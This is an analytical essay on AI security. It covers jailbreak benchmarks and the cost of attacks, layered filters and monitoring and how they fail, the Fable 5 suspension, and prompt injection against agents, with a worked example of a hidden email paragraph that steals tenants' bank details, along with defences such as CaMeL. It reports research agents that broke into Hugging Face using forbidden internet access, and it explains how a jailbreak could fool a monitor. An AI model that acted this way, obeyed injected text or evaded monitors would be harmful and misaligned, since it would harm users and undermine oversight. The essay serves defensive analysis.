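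Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds the systems impressive but far less capable than the tests suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend would predict. It also fell well short of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Naam attributes the gap to the tests' emphasis on tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where success is usually clear and an attacker's work doesn't need to be tidy.

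### Whether unreliability keeps AI out of use

A system capable of harm would have less opportunity to cause it if nobody trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that this happens in some fields. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the type of network behind modern language models. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because complicated models are hard to test in every situation that might arise, and regulators often enforce caution. Even in fields where many people use AI, they may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of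 working hours.

AI companies sometimes slow down too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August, although some other research was slowly resuming under new controls. OpenAI describes the cost and the research delays as significant.

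But these measures came after the break-in. As early as late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, as well as forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

Withholding the model from the public would not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. This is a problem for the view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model tools and computing power is a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory. But then the slow, regulated adoption they describe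 in medicine and criminal justice is little evidence of how quickly AI companies will use their own models.

Nearly all the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Wijk and colleagues used the same model to study the incident, and their account shows why people rely on systems they don't trust. They had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on site. They could not have done the study in that time without AI, so they assigned the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents and had to accept much of the analysis without checking it. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, and they could not rule out that the agents had lied.

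Something similar may be happening on a larger scale at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of the company published in November. Anthropic's researchers use its models mainly as assistants, not as replacements, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Even so, METR estimates that the company is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Both figures are very uncertain. METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, AI that still needs human supervision can greatly speed up AI development.

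*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts this distinction between reliability and impact. It agrees that reliability lags behind capability and that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's potential impact.

Unreliability slows adoption only when people notice it. A company that tests a model only on everyday work could miss a flaw like KataGo's. As models make fewer everyday mistakes, organisations will have less reason to keep them away from important work, even if the models are no harder to attack.

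## Whether jailbreaks make capable models dangerous in the wrong hands

Jailbreaks are more serious than KataGo's blind spot, which only made it lose games of Go, because someone who jailbreaks a language model can use whatever capabilities it has. A jailbreak is of little use to a hacker if the model can barely write a working program, but very useful if the model can find unknown flaws in other people's software. By this argument, fragility becomes more dangerous as models improve, even if they get no easier to break.

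Models have become more useful to people with bad intentions. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later, the best ones completed half of them, and one model could do some tasks that usually require ten years' experience. The institute also compared people without a scientific background who tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have.

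Making a weapon takes much more than a feasible procedure on paper, and there is less evidence of actual harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite cases of lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings. These cases show that people will try to use AI for harm, but not how much it added to what the attackers could have found out anyway.

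### Layers of safeguards

Safety training is now only one of several barriers between a user and harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the others used for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at its release in July 2026. While the model writes a reply, small classifiers check its activations (the intermediate numbers in its calculation) for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has assessed whether the content is harmful.

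A fast filter also scans every conversation for material about hacking, biology or chemistry. It sends any it finds to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which compares the text with a written list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. Other software looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban that customer's account. Researchers who prove their identity and purpose can apply for fewer restrictions.

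Layers of safeguards work best when they fail on different inputs. OpenAI tested its filters on deliberately difficult conversations and reported their recall, the share of harmful cases they caught. In biology, recall was 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for the model's replies and 94.8% overall. If the two checks failed independently, they would both miss only about 1.3% of cases, but they both missed 5.2%. Their misses overlapped much more in cybersecurity, where recall was 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for replies, but only 80.6% overall, compared with about 95% if the checks had failed independently.

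This comparison assumes that OpenAI measured all three figures on the same conversations and counted a case as caught if any one check caught it. If so, a conversation that gets past one filter usually gets past the other, at least in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters so that their failures will overlap less.

Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter would miss fewer harmful requests but block even more harmless ones.

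Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's filters block many requests that are probably innocent, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post on these filters, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The filters should always block requests for ransomware. They should also block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though security professionals write them every day. They block a large share of lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and should let ordinary debugging through. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users complained that the filters blocked too much.

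### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking has become harder. An AISI expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick that got one model to answer requests about biological weapons. For another model, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

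This fortyfold increase was measured in two models and for biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. AISI found much less progress in other domains, and simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of defense such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, better safety training, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. General ability contributed little. Models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack in a public contest.

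FAR.AI, a non-profit whose researchers include some of those who broke KataGo, compared four companies' models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried the attacks on 360 requests for help with harm in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber), though they dropped weak attacks before trying every request to save money. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

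| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The estimated cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for hacking alone, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. This is hard to reconcile with the full results, in which even the expert's attacks included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, down from ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. The other domains showed no such improvement.

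The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a working attack, not how hard it is to build a weapon with the answers. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it was relevant, specific and usable, but they did not test whether the instructions would work. In a sample that people had checked, their automatic grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the numbers for the two weak models are probably too low.

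The two zeros are harder to interpret because Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance, not ones that adapt to the target's replies. Fifteen hundred varied attacks are a much better test than the single template that Nasr and colleagues found misleading, but the zeros do not show that the two models could resist an attacker who learns from failure.

OpenAI had AISI attack GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds and fixed the weaknesses AISI reported. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

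AISI's testers had information that an ordinary attacker lacks. They knew the exact wording of the policy the filters enforce, and they could see each filter's verdict as it came in and read the safety reasoner's chain of thought. An outsider usually learns only that a request failed, but the testers could see which part of a prompt had caused the failure and change it.

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The company tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI made further repairs. But that last result applies to one attack, and AISI expects to find more jailbreaks like those it reported.

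Results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. FAR.AI's attacks had produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. The best-defended models can therefore stop someone who tries a large collection of known tricks, but not a skilled team with inside knowledge. A determined criminal group falls between the two, and nobody has measured how well one would do.

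### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to a commercial model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending their own systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

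The directive came from the Department of Commerce, according to the news account *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. On the day of the directive, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

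Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the jailbreak had given someone access to tasks within the safety margin, but not to any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also opened a scheme for security researchers to report new ones.

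Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release an advanced model at all. AISI's record supports this, since it has found much broader jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the government's position also had some basis. When officials first learn that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards, they can't immediately tell what else the same technique will make the model do, and Anthropic itself said the model behind Fable 5 was better at hacking than all but the most skilled people.

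### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. In July, Anthropic proposed a scale with four scores: how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily a criminal could learn of it. The total gives a rating from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

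The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a very similar scheme in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scheme also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without modification. It gets the top score for ease of deployment if a novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this version.

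Both schemes give the most weight to what a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing abilities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score nothing today because any security scanner can find the flaw. By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Fable 5 jailbreak would also get the lowest rating.

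This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor way to measure overall danger. Suppose a poorly protected model learns to write a new kind of malware. A jailbreak that gets the same malware from a well-protected model will then lose most of its score because the malware is available elsewhere, even though it is now easier to get. A company could truthfully report that all its known jailbreaks were minor while criminals got the same help from a competitor's model for $58.

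### Managing misuse with monitoring and bans

In 2024, some AI safety researchers argued that companies could keep misuse under control even if their models stayed easy to jailbreak. Their argument depends on how much help an attacker needs. One forbidden answer is unlikely to let an amateur make a biological weapon, but a group that keeps getting stuck in the laboratory might need hundreds of answers, and the company only has to catch the group once before it finishes.

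Suppose each harmful request has an independent chance d of leading the company to identify the attacker and ban the account for good. The chance of getting through n requests is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5% and the attacker needs 50 requests, this comes to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. A monitoring system that misses 95% of harmful requests would therefore stop about 92% of such attackers.

| Chance of detection per request | Attackers who get through 10 requests | 50 requests | 200 requests |
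|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost none |

Such a system can act on weaker evidence than a filter that has to block a reply on the spot. The company might have people read the most suspicious request in every thousand, ban anyone clearly trying to do harm, and report them to the police. It would not tell the attacker which request had caused the ban, so the attacker would have no chance to practise against the monitor. Such practice let AISI break GPT-5.6 Sol so quickly.

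Companies already work partly on this basis. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting through than about sustained help. It expects that someone working on a biological weapon would need repeated advice, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks after they happen.

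The 8% figure depends on its assumptions. If 200 groups tried, about 15 would get through 50 requests. The 2024 argument allows for this, since a company with several open police investigations could pay for more human review or close the service. But if there are no investigations, the company can't easily tell whether nobody is trying or its monitoring has failed.

The weakest assumption is that detections are independent. Suppose half the attackers know a form of words that the monitor never notices, while the other half have a 10% chance of detection on each request. The average chance of detection is still 5% at the start, but after 50 requests about half of all attackers are still active, instead of 8%, because the monitor has caught only those who don't know the wording. A universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitor would have this effect. Using several different monitors makes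 that less likely, but OpenAI's figures for cybersecurity suggest that different checks often miss the same conversations.

Bans must also be hard to escape. If each request has a 5% chance of being detected, 50 requests lead to two or three bans on average. An attacker who can open a new account after each ban loses only a few minutes and perhaps some money. To prevent this, companies would have to check customers' identities, at least before giving them access to dangerous subjects. This is easier in biology, where few customers need detailed help with viruses. A company could leave most of that material out of its main model's training data and offer a separate model to laboratories it has checked.

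Hacking requests are harder to separate from ordinary work, because hacking takes much the same skills as any good programming. But thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI adds to the damage mainly by making each attack cheaper. A company could miss some hacking requests without a disaster, as long as it noticed when their number began to climb. That reasoning fails if a single attack can do enormous damage. One such case, which OpenAI plans for, is a program that spreads by itself through widely used software. A company that reviewed requests only afterwards might not catch the attacker until the program was already spreading.

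Detection is also useless unless somebody acts on it, and OpenAI did not act in time on the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in.

Monitoring also doesn't remove the need for robust networks, because people can't read everything. Suppose a customer on a $20-a-month plan sends ten requests a day, and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. That takes 75 minutes a month and costs $18.75 at $15 an hour. If a filter could safely exclude 99% of the requests from review, the cost would fall to 19 cents. But an attacker can try to get requests into the 99% that nobody reads, so the saving depends on how hard the filter is to fool.

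The reply is still strong for biological weapons, where an attacker needs sustained help and companies can reasonably ask customers who they are. A monitor can then stop most attackers even if it is far from robust. But the tests by AISI and FAR.AI don't measure how long a criminal's account would last, so the 5% figure, the most important number in this calculation, is a guess.

### Models that anyone can download

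These safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Nobody monitors the conversations, and there is no account to ban. The user can leave out the filters and, with a little further training, remove the model's tendency to refuse. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

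Jailbreaking has become routine enough that FAR.AI's researchers used it to prepare their own study. They needed hundreds of harmful requests, along with sample answers to help them grade replies, and they got many of both from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

Developers could try to keep such models from learning the dangerous material. AISI describes early evidence that leaving harmful sources out of the training data can prevent a model from acquiring harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. It isn't yet clear how precisely this works, and it would be difficult in cybersecurity for the reason already given.

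At the end of 2025, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap has held, then between October 2026 and February 2027 open models should match the hacking ability that Anthropic released in June 2026. Safeguards on closed models, however good, can only delay misuse of that ability until then. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer. During it, software companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws in their own software, and governments can prepare.

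The delay helps more against some threats than others. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, an attacker can no longer use a model to exploit that flaw. Preparing for a new disease takes much longer than a few months, so a short delay does less to reduce the danger from biological weapons.

An attacker may not need to wait for an open model if a closed one is easy to jailbreak. If two closed models are equally capable and one costs $58 to jailbreak, the other's safeguards protect its owner's reputation more than they protect the public. They protect the public only to the extent that the well-defended model can do something its competitors can't. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to lead in some dangerous abilities, so their safeguards matter, but the benefit disappears once a competitor with weaker safeguards catches up.

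### Whether better alignment helps attackers

Work to reduce misalignment may make misuse worse. A model that misunderstands its instructions or pursues its own aims is less useful to criminals as well as to honest users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wasted days on a check that did not exist, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what its user wants more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. If developers get models to do exactly what their users intend, a jailbreak will give an attacker a more dependable tool.

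Whether better alignment reduces misuse depends on whom the model is aligned with. A model aligned only with its user would help even a murderer. Developers generally want a model that helps users within limits and keeps to those limits when users object. Better alignment of that kind should reduce misuse if the limits hold under attack. At present they often don't, and OpenAI's CyberGym test showed that a successful jailbreak can give the attacker nearly all of the model's ability.

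None of this is a good argument for leaving models misaligned. A model that ignores its user's wishes can do harm when no criminal is involved, and a company can't rely on the model's faults to appear only when a criminal is using it. Companies do need to strengthen their models' safeguards as they make the models more dependable.

OpenAI's biology tests show that reducing wrongful refusals can conflict with preventing unsafe replies. Without filters, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused about 8% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 1%, but the share of unsafe replies to the most dangerous requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. The increase is small, and the filters are meant to catch such replies.

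## How attackers take over AI agents through the text they read

In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who writes something the agent will later read. Unlike a jailbreak, it doesn't need a user who wants something forbidden. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against prompt injection, since the attacker may only want the agent to forward a document or pay a bill, which honest users ask for every day.

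Suppose Maria, who lets out flats, has an AI assistant that can read her inbox, open her files and send email. She asks it to summarise her unread messages. One of them looks like an enquiry about a flat, but the sender has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background. In it, the sender pretends to be writing from Maria's office and asks the assistant to send the tenants' bank details to an outside address.

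The assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, a list of tools, Maria's request and the text of the emails into one long sequence of tokens. The text loses its white color, so the model receives the hidden paragraph as ordinary text. The model then predicts what should come next. Training has made it likely to carry out requests and to put Maria's requests above anything in an email, but training doesn't guarantee either. If the paragraph is convincing enough, the model outputs a command to open the tenants' file and another to email it. The software runs both commands because the assistant has permission to open files and send email. Maria receives a tidy summary of her emails after the tenants' bank details have been sent from her own account.

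In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the underlying fault in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection to an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them, so it can mistake data for instructions. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", by analogy with programs that an outsider tricks into using permissions the outsider lacks.

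### Attacks on real products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within hours, researchers had fooled the agent with hidden text in ordinary web pages, according to Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*. Fortune (2025) reports that a few words in a shared Google document could also change what the agent did.

OpenAI then found a more elaborate attack itself, which it describes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the test, a user with a malicious email in their inbox asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent.

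Researchers carried out these attacks to expose the weakness, so they don't show that criminals were using it. But the attacks worked on Atlas when it was already on sale. Another product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a flaw known as EchoLeak that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

### How often the attacks work

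The success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 simulated cases of theft, unauthorised payments and similar harm. The defences included filters, warnings in the prompt, and extra training on examples of agents resisting an attack. The researchers had full access to the agents and defences, and used a gradient search to find text that would make the agent follow the injected command. When the defence was a filter, they searched for text that would also fool the filter.

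Every defence failed more than half the time. One filter had caught 61% of the original injections, but it caught only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. The second agent had obeyed only 9% of the original injections when it had no defence, so adaptive attacks on the defended agent succeeded far more often than the original attacks had on the undefended one. Both agents used small models, and an outsider would rarely have the weights of a commercial model, but Nasr and colleagues' later study of twelve defences had similar results with larger models.

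An attacker without access to a model's weights can still learn from failed attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacking model saw each reply and changed its approach, while the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts. The first attempt succeeded at most 1% of the time, but 15 rounds raised the success rate to between 8.3% and 19.0%. Repetition may explain much of the increase, since at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 14% of the time if each had a 1% chance. An attacker who sends an email also may not see how the agent responds, which would make adapting harder.

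A model's overall score can miss weaknesses in particular scenarios that an attacker could look for. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well across the whole benchmark, but in one scenario attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

Companies' own figures have improved quickly. Anthropic reported that in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with added safeguards, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The table adds results from broader tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder, TechFeed and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide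 Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Because the tests differ, only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, older test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–1% | 8.3% in 15 |
| Jain and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0–1% | 11.1% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, newer test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
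| Gray Swan, newer test | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, public tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | not reported | 2.3% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, public tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | not reported | 94.3% in 15 |

The best models are now much harder to hijack than the worst. But the newer Gray Swan test draws on 1,130 attacks, and an attacker who designs new ones for a particular model may succeed more often. Not every company publishes comparable figures. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and that Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. According to Cross, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13% of indirect injections, so about one in 35 gets through.

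Even a very low success rate can make an attack worthwhile, because sending email costs almost nothing. If a million people had assistants that followed 0.2% of injected instructions, one malicious email sent to all of them would hijack about 2,000 assistants.

Training on more attacks doesn't always make a model harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful injections and another on 4,282 from a different tool. They tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The most successful attack against each copy hijacked the first on 47.5% of the tasks and the second on 27.5%. The larger collection seems to have consisted mostly of the same few tricks in different words.

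The researchers got better results by rewarding the attack tool for finding new techniques and by training the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a standard test. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

### Whether anyone can solve it completely

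OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hopes to make attacks harder by finding them before attackers do. It searches for them with an automated attacker that can simulate the agent's response to an injection and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, before finalizing the injection.

David C is also doubtful. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as programmers can prevent database injection, and he advises organisations not to use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He worries about a repeat of the 2000s, when developers built databases into websites without protecting them and a decade of break-ins followed.

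Both statements came before the Opus 5 results, which are weaker evidence of a solution than The Decoder's headline suggests. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Future attackers will also try attacks that aren't in the sample.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even if a model sometimes obeys the wrong person, its developers can limit the consequences. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails Maria can't open her tenants' file, so her assistant shouldn't be able to open it while reading the stranger's email. The attacker could then still use the hidden paragraph to spoil her summary, but not to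 steal anything.

One defense is to divide the work between two agents. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), one agent reads untrusted text and passes on a summary, and another has the tools that can send or delete things. Separation alone cut the attack success rate by a factor of 323, and adding a fixed format for the summaries reduced it to zero. But injected text still got into 63.7% of the summaries, and the tests didn't include attacks designed to survive being summarized.

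Strict limits also rule out a lot of useful work. Maria might want her assistant to read a tenant's complaint about a leak and then email a plumber, which involves acting on text someone else wrote.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zürich published in March 2025, allows some of this work without relying on the model's judgement. CaMeL divides the job between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

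Suppose Maria asks the assistant to email her plumber the address in a tenant's latest message. The privileged model sees her request and a list of tools, but not the message. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the address and emails it to the plumber. The interpreter runs this program and, to extract the address, gives the message to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels that value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before using any tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to an email address taken from a stranger's message.

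In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Trusted information alone determines the program, and untrusted data can affect which of its branches the interpreter follows but can't add a new one. Even if the quarantined model fully obeys a hidden command in the tenant's message to send out bank details, it can only return a wrong address, because the program has no step that opens the bank file. Unlike the certified defences for image classifiers, this guarantee needs no perturbation budget and holds however badly the quarantined model behaves.

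Agents complete fewer tasks when CaMeL protects them. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five language models on 112 professional tasks that require several agents to work together. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The privileged model has to plan without access to the data, so it must be told in advance what each tool will return. It also can't handle a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email says", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

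Planning blind is even harder for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that such plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for an agent that uses ordinary software tools. Their blind-planning agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading commercial models.

A company might prefer a weaker defence that lets its agent get more work done. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the success rate of newly written attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a defence called PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. But those attacks were not designed to beat PromptArmor, so the difference in security might be much larger against an attacker who adapts to the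 defence.

CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't rule out attacks that plant false information instead of commands, such as the wrong address for the leak. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that these attacks worked 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies, in a test where planted commands almost never worked against any defence. Stricter policies reduced the figure to zero, but somebody has to write them, and it is hard to anticipate every harmful use of data in a real workplace.

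Foerster and colleagues describe a related trick for web browsing. Most of their plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website without departing from its plan.

The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another email a summary to a coworker. A command hidden in the database passed through the first agent as data but reached the second as part of its instructions, and the second agent emailed the details to an outsider. On average, their simulated attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% when the researchers also kept instructions and data separate between agents.

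Copying only part of CaMeL's design may not help much. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL with agents that type commands directly into a computer, and found that it hardly changed the attacks' success rate.

### Whether good intentions are enough

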